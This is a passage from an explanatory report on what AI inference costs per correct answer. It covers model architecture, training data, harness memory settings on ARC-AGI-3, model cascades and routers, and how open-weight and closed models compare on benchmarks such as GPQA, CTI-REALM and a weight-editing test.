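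But Gundlach and colleagues warn that the design may not have caused the gap. The mixture-of-experts models in their sample are often newer, and may also have better training data and methods. The plateau for dense models could partly reflect their age. Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model from 2026, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.45 a task, while OpenAI's o3 had scored 6.5% at $0.83 in June 2025. This shows how much a year of progress can do for a dense model, but ARC-AGI-2 is a different benchmark, so the result doesn't show where dense models would level off on GPQA today.

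DeepSeek's comparison has the same weakness. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, before its final stages of training, already beat the corresponding version of V3.2 on most of its internal benchmarks, and attributes this to a more parameter-efficient design. But V4 also changed the attention, the connections between layers, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training, and the training itself, which used 32 trillion tokens. Any of these could explain part of the gain.

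### When only the training data change

DatologyAI trained small models that answer questions about images, with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. At each size, it trained one model on a standard public dataset and another on its own curated version, which favours short, correct answers, and kept the design and everything else the same. It then tested both on 20 benchmarks.

| Parameters | Operations per correct answer, standard data | Operations per correct answer, curated data | Saving | Gain in accuracy |
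|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.23 trillion | 0.10 trillion | 2.2× | 13.3 points |
| 2 billion | 0.43 trillion | 0.27 trillion | 1.6× | 11.9 points |
| 4 billion | 0.96 trillion | 0.41 trillion | 2.3× | 14.2 points |

Better data made the models more accurate and cheaper per correct answer at every size. At 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose from about 55% to 69%, which by itself would cut the cost per correct answer by a factor of 1.26. Shorter answers cut it by a further factor of about 1.9. A buyer comparing these two models might well have attributed the difference to a better architecture.

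The largest figure in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* should be read with more caution because it compares models that differ in much more than their data. Qwen3.5-4B, a model of the same size from another developer, reasons before it answers. It was 70.4% accurate but wrote 1,284 tokens per answer on average, while the curated model wrote about 30. The formula gives 2 × 4 billion × 1,284 ÷ 0.704, or about 14.6 trillion operations per correct answer, 35 times as many as the curated model. Long reasoning did beat curation in four of eight groups of abilities among models with 2 billion parameters, and in one of eight among those with 4 billion.

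DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result, but its matched pairs are the cleanest comparison of training described here. The models are small and their answers are short. An agent repairing software may not be able to cut its tokens by the same factor, because many of them go to commands it needs to run.

### Paying for training or paying for tokens

A developer can reach a given score by training a model with more computation, or by training it with less and letting it generate more tokens at inference. An equal-capability curve shows the combinations of training computation and inference tokens that reach the same score.

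Ruiloba Portilla estimated such curves from published results by grouping models by training computation and token use, then averaging the best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (25-fold), but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

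Token counts overstate the extra computation because a model trained with less computation is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of parameters grows with the square root of training computation. A model trained with a tenth of the computation would then have about 3.2 times fewer parameters, so using 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much computation.

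Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the model is used. Suppose one model costs $50 million to train and 1 cent per answer, and another costs $5 million to train and 4.5 cents per answer. The second costs $45 million less to train but 3.5 cents more per answer, so it is cheaper overall only up to about 1.3 billion answers. A developer with many users should therefore spend more on training to make inference cheap. Models seem to be moving that way. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training budget.

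Using more tokens can make up for less training only within limits. Beyond some number of tokens, a lightly trained model stops improving, and a model that has to answer in very few tokens gains less and less from further training. The number of extra tokens needed to make up for less training also varies by task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and trained the larger one with nine times as much computation. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points per extra token as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more points per extra token.

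The models behind these estimates differ in many ways besides training computation, including their age and data, so the 14-fold figure is only a rough guide.

### Tiny networks trained on the puzzles

Some networks that are not language models have solved some of the puzzles in ARC Prize's benchmarks very cheaply. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In each of up to 16 rounds, the model updates a set of working notes from the puzzle and its draft answer, then updates the draft from the notes. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 after about 20 minutes of training per puzzle on one gaming graphics card.

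Something other than recursion may explain the Tiny Recursive Model's performance. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small, ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, that scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 without recursion. Training took an hour and a half on one RTX 5090 graphics card, and training and answering together cost 67 cents. The paper also points out that the Tiny Recursive Model's count of 7 million parameters leaves out more than 100 million others, which store information about individual puzzles.

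The post tests the effect of design by itself, which is rare. The full network records each cell's position in three dimensions. When the author recorded it as a place in one long list instead, the score fell 20 points to 24%. Removing the part of the network that stores a separate description of each puzzle also cut the score to 24%. The puzzles and the training method stayed the same, and the drops are far too large to be luck, so these design changes caused them.

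The price of such systems is hard to compare with a language model's. Dividing 67 cents by the number of puzzles gives a fraction of a cent each, but nobody can buy one answer at that price, because the network trains on all the puzzles together. Training it on each puzzle separately lowered the score to 20%. The usual cost per task for language models also leaves out their enormous training costs.

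Other specialised systems cost even less per task. The newsletter article *reasoning for a tenth of a cent* reports that BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter network from the company Pathway, scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 a task. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort scored 34.2% at 11 times the cost. These figures are based on material from Pathway. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network. It solved 13.3% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each, or about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

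### Same hardware, very different scores

ARC Prize's annual contest limits hardware instead of reporting costs afterwards, which makes it useful for comparing designs. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the 2026 target was 85% on a private set of puzzles within the efficiency limits of Kaggle, the site that hosts the contest. An entry must answer 240 hidden puzzles in at most 12 hours on four L4 chips, without internet access. That allows 48 chip-hours in total, or 12 chip-minutes per puzzle. At an illustrative $1 per chip-hour, a puzzle costs 20 cents, the same as ARC Prize gave for the 2025 winner.

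*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%. The best score a year earlier was 24.03% on the same hardware budget, so the rise is a large shift to a better curve of score against cost. Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles, but the press reports don't name its model, so the score is not evidence about small networks.

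Other entries' scores show how much depended on model design and how much on other factors. These scores all come from the leaderboard the contest used before final scoring.

| System | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 76 million | 35.69% |
| Grid model based on Qwen3-4B (Nguyen and Trinh, average of five runs) | 4 billion | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Nguyen and Trinh) | 27 billion, dense | 44.03% |
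| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Nguyen and Trinh) | 6 billion active | 56.67% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Frieder) | 6 billion active | 87.22% |

When one team ran both models on identical hardware, the mixture of experts scored more than 12 points higher than the dense model. The last row comes from *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), in which Frieder started from the same mixture-of-experts model and scored 30 points more than Nguyen and Trinh. (Frieder counts the model's total parameters as 176 billion, not 125 billion.) Frieder had several agents write and test programs for each puzzle and compressed the model's experts to 3 bits per parameter. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score. The 30-point gap between two uses of one model is more than twice the gap between the dense and mixture-of-experts models, so the 12-point gap can't confidently be attributed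 to architecture.

The 76-million-parameter network scored about as well as the 4-billion-parameter model, given that identical runs of the larger model varied by about 2 points. Small specialised networks can therefore compete with small pretrained ones on these puzzles, but the best entries using general models scored far higher.

### Do cheap puzzle results carry over?

A network trained only on coloured-grid puzzles can't answer a medical question or repair a program, so its cost per correct answer doesn't indicate what those tasks would cost. The puzzles also suit low-compute search unusually well, because a solver can test a proposed rule on the example pairs before it answers.

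Transfer is difficult even between similar puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh generated almost 96,000 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules to train their 4-billion-parameter model. Training on 1,920 real tasks raised the model's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and no version trained on artificial puzzles did better. The artificial puzzles differed from the real ones in many ways. For example, most of their outputs were smaller than the inputs, while in real puzzles the two are usually the same size.

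General models don't automatically transfer their skill either. ARC-AGI-3 replaces ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. In ARC Prize's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-6.1 Sol reached 94.2% and 96.4%. The harness accounts for part of such gaps between models.

Some of the methods may still be useful elsewhere. Case and Danger adapted their program to find differential equations in sparse, noisy data from physics, biology and business, and report that it rediscovered known ones. They had to build a new version for this, so only the approach carried over, not the trained system or its cost. Compressed attention and mixture of experts seem more general, because they reduce the work per token whatever the text is about.

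### A test that would isolate the design

To show that architecture causes a saving, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in architecture, using the same data, tokenizer, training computation and later training stages. The developer should also put equal effort into tuning each design's settings, such as the learning rate, because settings that suit a dense model may work badly for a mixture of experts. The developer should train each model several times, then measure whole inference scaling curves. A design that lowers the cost per token may still save nothing if the model needs more tokens.

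Changing the data as well would show how the two causes combine. The next table uses invented costs per correct answer.

| | Old training data | New training data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Mixture of experts | $0.60 | $0.20 |

With the data held fixed, the mixture-of-experts design cuts cost by a factor of 1.7 on the old data and 2.5 on the new. The fivefold saving from the old dense model to the new mixture of experts also includes the effect of the new data. Most public comparisons contain only those two models, the top-left and bottom-right cells, so readers can't separate the two effects and may credit the whole saving to the design.

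Filling in all four cells is practical for small models, as DatologyAI's matched pairs and the puzzle transformer show. It is much harder at the scale where mixture of experts seems to help most. If experts need a minimum size to be useful, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, a test on small models might show no benefit from a design that works well in large ones.

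## How the software around the model changes cost and score

Frieder's entry in the ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 30 points more than Nguyen and Trinh's with the same model, but the entries differed in so many other ways that the gap is hard to explain. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are easier to interpret, because OpenAI and ARC Prize have each run one model on the same games in two harnesses.

In ARC-AGI-3, players discover each game's rules by acting, and scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. The scores measure efficiency as well as success, so they aren't strictly pass rates. Every action requires a call to the model, though several actions can share one call, and the model can't use anything from earlier calls that the harness doesn't pass on.

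### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to the harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving it with its past moves and some brief notes on the next turn. The harness also used rolling truncation, which deletes the oldest messages once the conversation passes 175,000 characters.

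OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation (retained reasoning). It also used compaction, which summarises old turns instead of deleting them, as AISI's harness did. With both changes, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

These figures combine the effects of both changes, so they don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming the harness for a low score. But ARC Prize has since found a large effect in its own tests.

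### Paying twice for the same thought

Suppose an agent playing a 100-move game needs 3,000 reasoning tokens to work out the rules and, once it knows them, 200 more to choose each move. Prices are the same as for the forty-turn agent ($2 per million input tokens, $10 for output and $0.20 for cached input), and the example leaves out the text of the game.

An agent that keeps its reasoning works out the rules once. It writes 3,000 tokens to do this and 200 for each of 100 moves, and these 23,000 tokens cost 23 cents. It also rereads its earlier reasoning before every move, about 1.3 million tokens in total, but nearly all of them come from the cache, so they cost only about 30 cents. The total is about 53 cents.

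If the harness discards the reasoning, the agent has to work out the rules again before each move. Over 100 moves, it writes 100 × 3,200 = 320,000 tokens, which cost $3.20, six times as much as when the harness keeps the reasoning. At these prices, generating the reasoning again costs 50 times as much as rereading it from the cache.

In a real game, the moves would also get worse. The agent's theory on move 11 may differ from its theory on move 10, so it may abandon a plan halfway or repeat an experiment. Each wasted action uses more tokens and lowers the score. Rolling truncation adds to the problem, because the agent can no longer see its early moves or work out again what it learned from them. Truncation can also make caching less effective, since providers reuse stored text only when a new request begins the same way as an earlier one.

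Good notes can replace some of the lost reasoning. If the agent writes the rules down in 100 tokens, it doesn't need to derive them again. When a harness keeps only notes, the score therefore depends on the model's note-taking as well as its play.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for both kinds of harness. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it keeps the reasoning between requests, in a form users can't read, and compacts long conversations. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code, so extra tools don't explain the gap between the two harnesses' results.

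| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The best Standard run scored 62.7% for $26,098, and the best Provider Adapter run scored 99.9% for $18,817. Every adapter run cost less than the cheapest Standard run and scored at least 34 points higher than the best Standard run. The adapter shifted the whole cost-score curve, and no reasoning effort in the Standard harness came close to matching the adapter results. This is also an extreme case of decoupling, a large change in cost or score without a matching change in the other, because the score rose while the cost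 fell.

Unusually, maximum reasoning effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses. A model that reasons more before each step probably needs fewer steps, and each step it avoids saves the cost of processing the history again.

The row for no reasoning effort complicates OpenAI's explanation. The adapter raised the score by more than 60 points at that setting. If the setting really turns private reasoning off, there was none for the adapter to preserve, so most of the gain must come from something else it keeps, such as a fuller record of the game.

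ARC Prize also compared the two harnesses on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both. On these, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, so part of the saving does not come from solving more games. Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster. These combinations probably include more of the easier games, because Astra had to solve them in the weaker harness too, so the saving may differ on the others.

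Each score comes from a single run, so the differences among the adapter's six scores may be chance, but the gap between the harnesses is much too large and consistent for that. Each of the twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

### Should every model use the same harness?

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and its staff believe a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness. A harness can contain its builder's knowledge of the test. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game the harness's builders knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

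That result is a good reason to exclude harnesses built for particular games, but a much weaker reason to exclude retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no information about ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. A test without those settings therefore measures a different system from the one most customers use.

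François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI and co-founded ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his response to OpenAI. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he thinks this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

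A common harness can still favour some models. The dispute in July was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. In the newest results, the same minimal harness also lowers models' scores by very different amounts. The Standard scores come from Faisal and the adapter scores from ARC Prize's results table. That table doesn't name the harness, but its figures match Faisal's adapter scores for the two models where Faisal gives both scores.

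| Model | Standard | Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The three models' scores span 31 points in the Standard harness but are within 2.5 points of each other with the adapter. The adapter results show what each model can do in these games but hardly distinguish the models. They are more relevant to choosing a product, because customers can use the same features. The Standard scores are more useful for comparing how models perform when they have to manage their own memory.

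Comparisons across harnesses cause the most confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% comes from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, though many people compare the two directly. Within the Standard harness, the best score rose 55 points between models, from 7.8% to 62.7%, and changing the harness added the other 37. OpenAI's comparison of its 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% has a similar problem. OpenAI's result comes from the public games and its own harness, while Opus 5's comes from the official test, which uses a different, unpublished set of games.

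### Simple agents against elaborate ones

Whether a more elaborate harness is worth its cost was already in doubt in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three prominent agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. All three ran the model's code against example tests. When the code failed, LDB debugged it, Reflexion had the model write down what went wrong before trying again, and LATS explored several other solutions.

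Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three simple methods:

- Retry asks the same model again, up to five times, until the code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random, after each failure.
- Escalation starts with the small model Llama-3 8B and moves to more expensive models, ending with GPT-4, as long as the tests fail.

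Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than a version of LDB built on GPT-3.5, at less than half the cost. Repeated attempts could match gains that designers had credited to planning and reflection in their elaborate agents.

HumanEval problems are short, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that reflection and debugging might be more useful on harder programming tasks. The Astra results have since shown that the harness matters a great deal on long tasks. But the adapter's advantage came from better memory, and there is still little evidence that complex arrangements of agents are worth their cost.

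ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists harnesses that outside developers built for the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The last column shows the average cost per game over all 25.

| Harness | Design | Score | Cost | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam (May 2026) | six agents with fixed roles and shared files | 38.1% | $18,000 | $720 |
| baseline1 (July 2026) | one coding agent that writes and tests a model of the game in Python | 99.0% | $400 | $16 |
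| Retrodict (July 2026) | one agent that checks each theory against the recorded game before acting | 99.9% | $654 | $26 |
| Tycho (July 2026) | one continuing conversation, with a helper that builds a model of the game | 100% | $2,986 | $119 |

The developers reported these scores themselves, used different underlying models and could practise on the same public games. The harness alone therefore can't explain the 45-fold cost difference between DreamTeam and baseline1, especially since much stronger models came out between May and July. The results do show that an agent can play these games well for about what ARC Prize paid its human testers, which was about $12.78 per game attempted plus $5 for each one completed.

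Another way to save tokens is to keep the full history outside the conversation and let the agent search it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness based on this method, called PRO-LONG. In the underlying research, PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores. The agent reads only the parts of its history that it needs, whereas with retained reasoning it rereads everything at the cached rate.

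### A cheap model first

Kapoor and colleagues' escalation method is a cascade, in which an expensive model takes over when a cheap one's answer fails a check. The arithmetic is the same as for a low-effort attempt followed by a high-effort one. If the cheap attempt costs c, the expensive one costs d and the cascade escalates a share e of the tasks, then

expected cost per task = c + e × d

With c = $0.10, d = $1.00 and e = 40%, the average task costs $0.10 + 0.40 × $1.00 = $0.50, half the price of always using the expensive model.

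A router instead picks a model before either has tried the task. This avoids paying for failed attempts by the cheaper model, so the cost is (1 − e) × c + e × d, or $0.46 in this example. Routing is harder because a router must judge the task from its description, while a cascade can inspect an answer.

### How mistakes in the check limit the gain

A check can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Suppose the cheap model solves 60% of tasks and the expensive one solves 90% of the tasks it receives.

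| System | Share escalated | Cost per task | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive model alone | n/a | $1.00 | 90.0% |
| Cascade, perfect check | 40% | $0.50 | 96.0% |
| Cascade, check rejects 20% of right answers | 52% | $0.62 | 94.8% |
| Cascade, check accepts 20% of wrong answers | 32% | $0.42 | 88.8% |
| Cascade, check makes both mistakes | 44% | $0.54 | 87.6% |

A check that rejects right answers raises the bill, where the buyer can see the waste, but one that accepts wrong answers lowers it. A cascade with the second kind of check can therefore look like the best value while passing fewer tasks than the expensive model alone. The table also overstates the cascade's pass rate, because the tasks that the cheap model fails are usually harder than average and the expensive model will solve fewer than 90% of them.

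Routers have a similar weakness. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, describe a case in which the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one 99%, and the buyer wants 98%. If the router can't distinguish easy requests from hard ones, it must choose between the models at random and send 89% of requests to the expensive one. At a 25-fold price difference, costs fall only 1.12-fold. A router that identified exactly which requests the cheap model would fail could reach 98% by sending about 8% to the expensive model, and costs would fall about 8.5-fold.

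Hard requests also tend to be long. By the same formula, sending only 2% of requests to a model that costs 25 times as much cuts costs 16.9-fold compared with sending it every request. If those requests use 100 times as many tokens as the others, Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that the saving is only 1.46-fold. The escalated share therefore has to be measured by spending, because the share of requests can be very misleading.

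An average pass rate can also hide which requests a model gets wrong. In another of their examples, a cheap model answers 99% of requests correctly, but the other 1% are questions about drug interactions, and it gets them all wrong.

### A cascade on real software bugs

Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested a cascade on SWE-bench Verified. It gave each task to a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters), and escalated to a large one, GLM-4.7 (355 billion), if the small model ran out of time, produced no usable repair or failed the benchmark's tests. The researchers ran each model once on every task, then used the records of 466 tasks to calculate what the cascade would have cost. They measured cost in GPU-hours, the time a task occupies the chips multiplied by the number of chips.

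| System | GPU-hours | Saving | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 2,585 | n/a | 71.2% |
| Cascade | 2,160 | 16.4% | 73.4% |
| Router that knows each task's difficulty | 2,122 | 17.9% | 73.4% |

The saving was 33.5% on the easiest tasks. The small model solved 62% of those, 36% of the medium ones and 2% of the hard ones, so a buyer with mostly hard tasks would save little or lose money.

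The pass rate couldn't have fallen in this experiment, because the cascade used the benchmark's own tests to decide which tasks to escalate and gave each escalated task the large model's recorded result. It therefore solved every bug that either model had solved, and the rise of 2.2 points may only mean that two attempts succeed more often than one. A programmer without those tests would lose some of the saving and some of the accuracy.

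Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues argue that a time limit is a good way to decide when to escalate, because the small model tends to finish quickly on tasks it can solve. But the cascade saved the most with the longest limit they tried, two hours, which was also the limit for any run. So the tests probably determined most of the escalations.

They also conclude that complex routers may be overkill, since theirs saved only 1.5 points more than the cascade. But their router used people's estimates of how long each bug would take to fix, which don't show whether this small model can fix it. A router that perfectly predicted the small model's failures would avoid all of that model's wasted attempts. If every attempt by a given model cost the same, the study's figures imply that such a router would save about 30%. Nobody has built one, but there is more room for improvement than the comparison suggests.

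The cascade roughly doubled the average time per task, from 41.6 to 84.5 minutes. With a 30-minute limit on the small model, the average was 65.5 minutes. That delay may be acceptable for work that runs overnight but not for a programmer waiting for the result.

### Switching models in the middle of a task

An agent makes many calls per task, so a developer could also choose a model separately for each call. *Brick* (2026) explains that cascades suit this badly because they start again with the cheap model on every call, even if that model failed on the previous one. The cost of rejected attempts therefore grows with the number of calls. A router adds only the cost of its own decision to each call.

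*AgentRouter* (2026) describes another risk of routing each call separately. If the cheap model makes a subtle mistake that nobody catches, the mistake becomes part of the history, and the expensive model then reasons from a false premise. Switching models also reduces the benefit of caching, because one model can't use text that the provider has cached for another. The software-bug cascade avoided the first problem by starting the large model from the original code, but the large model then had to repeat any useful work the small model had done.

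## Open-weight and closed models on the frontier

Setting up a cascade requires choosing a cheap model to try first and a strong one to fall back on, and often choosing between open-weight and closed models. How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on what the comparison holds fixed.

### Three gaps on one chart

The score gap is the difference in pass rate between the best open-weight model and the best closed model at the same cost. The cost gap is the cost ratio between the cheapest open-weight model and the cheapest closed model that reach the same pass rate. The delay is the time between the first closed model to reach a pass rate and the first open-weight model to do so. The next table shows an invented market in September.

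| Model | Type | Released | Cost per task | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | closed | January | $2.00 | 60% |
| G | closed | June | $4.00 | 75% |
| H | closed | June | $0.40 | 45% |
| J | open-weight | September | $0.50 | 60% |

With a budget of 50 cents per task, the open-weight model J passes 60% of tasks and the closed model H passes 45%. With a budget of $4, the closed model G passes 75%, which is 15 points more than the best open-weight model. At a pass rate of 60%, J costs a quarter as much as the closed model F. At 75%, the cost gap is undefined because no open-weight model scores that high. Open-weight models reached 60% eight months after closed models did. The comparison between open-weight and closed models therefore depends on the budget or pass rate at which it is made.

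Real charts have the same ambiguity. On the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model in June, scored 60, nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

### Open-weight models at the cheap end

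Gundlach and colleagues drew a frontier for GPQA Diamond using models and prices up to November 2025. Open-weight models made up most of the frontier at low and middle costs, while the models with the lowest error rates were mostly closed. An earlier Epoch AI study had estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. The two results are compatible because the earlier study measured the lag in top performance without considering cost.

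The frontier is based on a single benchmark. Epoch AI had tested almost no open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, so the data couldn't show whether the pattern held for software repair. Gundlach and colleagues also used the price of the cheapest provider, which helps open-weight models most because they have many providers.

Among models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA, the price of closed models dropped suddenly, while the price of open-weight models did not. Gundlach and colleagues take this as a sign of competitive pressure on closed models, since a purely technical improvement would probably have made both kinds cheaper.

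### Level on a security benchmark

Unlike in the GPQA chart, open-weight models are also at the top in CTI-REALM, a benchmark from 2026. It gives an agent access to a library of reports on cyberattacks and a store of computer logs. The agent has to find out which logs would record an attack, search them and write a rule that detects it. The score, called the reward, runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit, so it isn't strictly a pass rate. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 19 open-weight and seven closed models on the benchmark's 50 tasks, and the table shows ten of these models.

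| Model | Type | Reward | Cost of all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | open-weight | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | closed | 0.71 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 0.69 | $50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open-weight | 0.68 | $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 0.68 | at least $9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | closed | 0.65 | at least $3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open-weight | 0.63 | $1 |
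| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 0.55 | at least $0.28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 0.34 | $3 |

The researchers found no published rate for the GPT-5.6 models' cached tokens and counted them as free, so the costs of these models are minimums. If Luna's true cost is still below $1, the frontier consists of Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3-flash.

These results depend on a higher message limit than the benchmark's default. CTI-REALM normally stops an agent after 70 messages and gives it zero if it hits the limit, even on the stages it has completed, which is an unusually harsh form of budget censoring. At that limit, Kimi K3 had the highest reward, 0.69, and led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.010, well within the margin of error. Garg and colleagues then raised the limit to as many as 300 messages. The reward for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had run out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks, rose by more than 0.1,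 and GLM-5.3-flash gained even more.

GLM-5.3-flash's lead is less secure than it appears in the table. Its score of 0.74 comes from a run with a 150-message limit, in which the researchers repeated the two tasks that hit the limit. A complete run with a 300-message limit scored 0.703, which would have put the model third, behind Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6. The two runs differ by 0.04, almost as much as the 0.05 between GLM-5.3-flash and Claude Opus 5.

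Repeating only the unfinished tasks also introduces a small bias. An attempt may run long because it is going badly, and a repeat gives the model a fresh start instead of making it continue. With two repeated tasks out of 50, the bias can add at most 0.04 to the reward. Garg and colleagues rightly treat the leading models as tied.

The cost gap is much larger than these errors, but its size depends on the closed model chosen. Claude Opus 5 cost about 30 times as much as GLM-5.3-flash, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned almost the same reward as Opus 5, cost at least five times as much as GLM-5.3-flash. The comparison left out GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both available since September, but included open-weight models from the same autumn. It shows that open-weight models matched the summer's closed models at a lower cost.

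Which model is better also depends on what the buyer needs. Half of the reward comes from whether the final search query finds the right log entries, and Grok 4.6 scored 0.68 on that half to GLM-5.3-flash's 0.62. GLM-5.3-flash scored higher overall because it did better at the earlier research. A security team that cares only about the query might prefer Grok 4.6, the closed model, but it would have to value the difference highly to pay at least 14 times as much.

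### Far behind on an unfamiliar task

A test published a month later gave nearly the opposite result. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026), an agent receives the parameters of a small language model and edits them directly, without training. It has to work out how someone altered the model, change one of its behaviours, or teach it a skill such as writing database queries. The score is an average over 168 scored tasks, where 0 is no better than a baseline and 100 is perfect.

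| Model | Type | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 51.0 | $0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 37.6 | $4.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | 33.7 | $1.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | closed | 29.0 | $0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | closed | 8.9 | $0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open-weight | 7.5 | $0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 6.8 | $0.01 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | open-weight | 4.5 | $0.18 |
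| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open-weight | 4.4 | $0.06 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | open-weight | 4.1 | no list price |

The frontier here consists of four closed models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43 points more than the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B and cost less. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored slightly more than Qwen at about a twenty-eighth of the cost.

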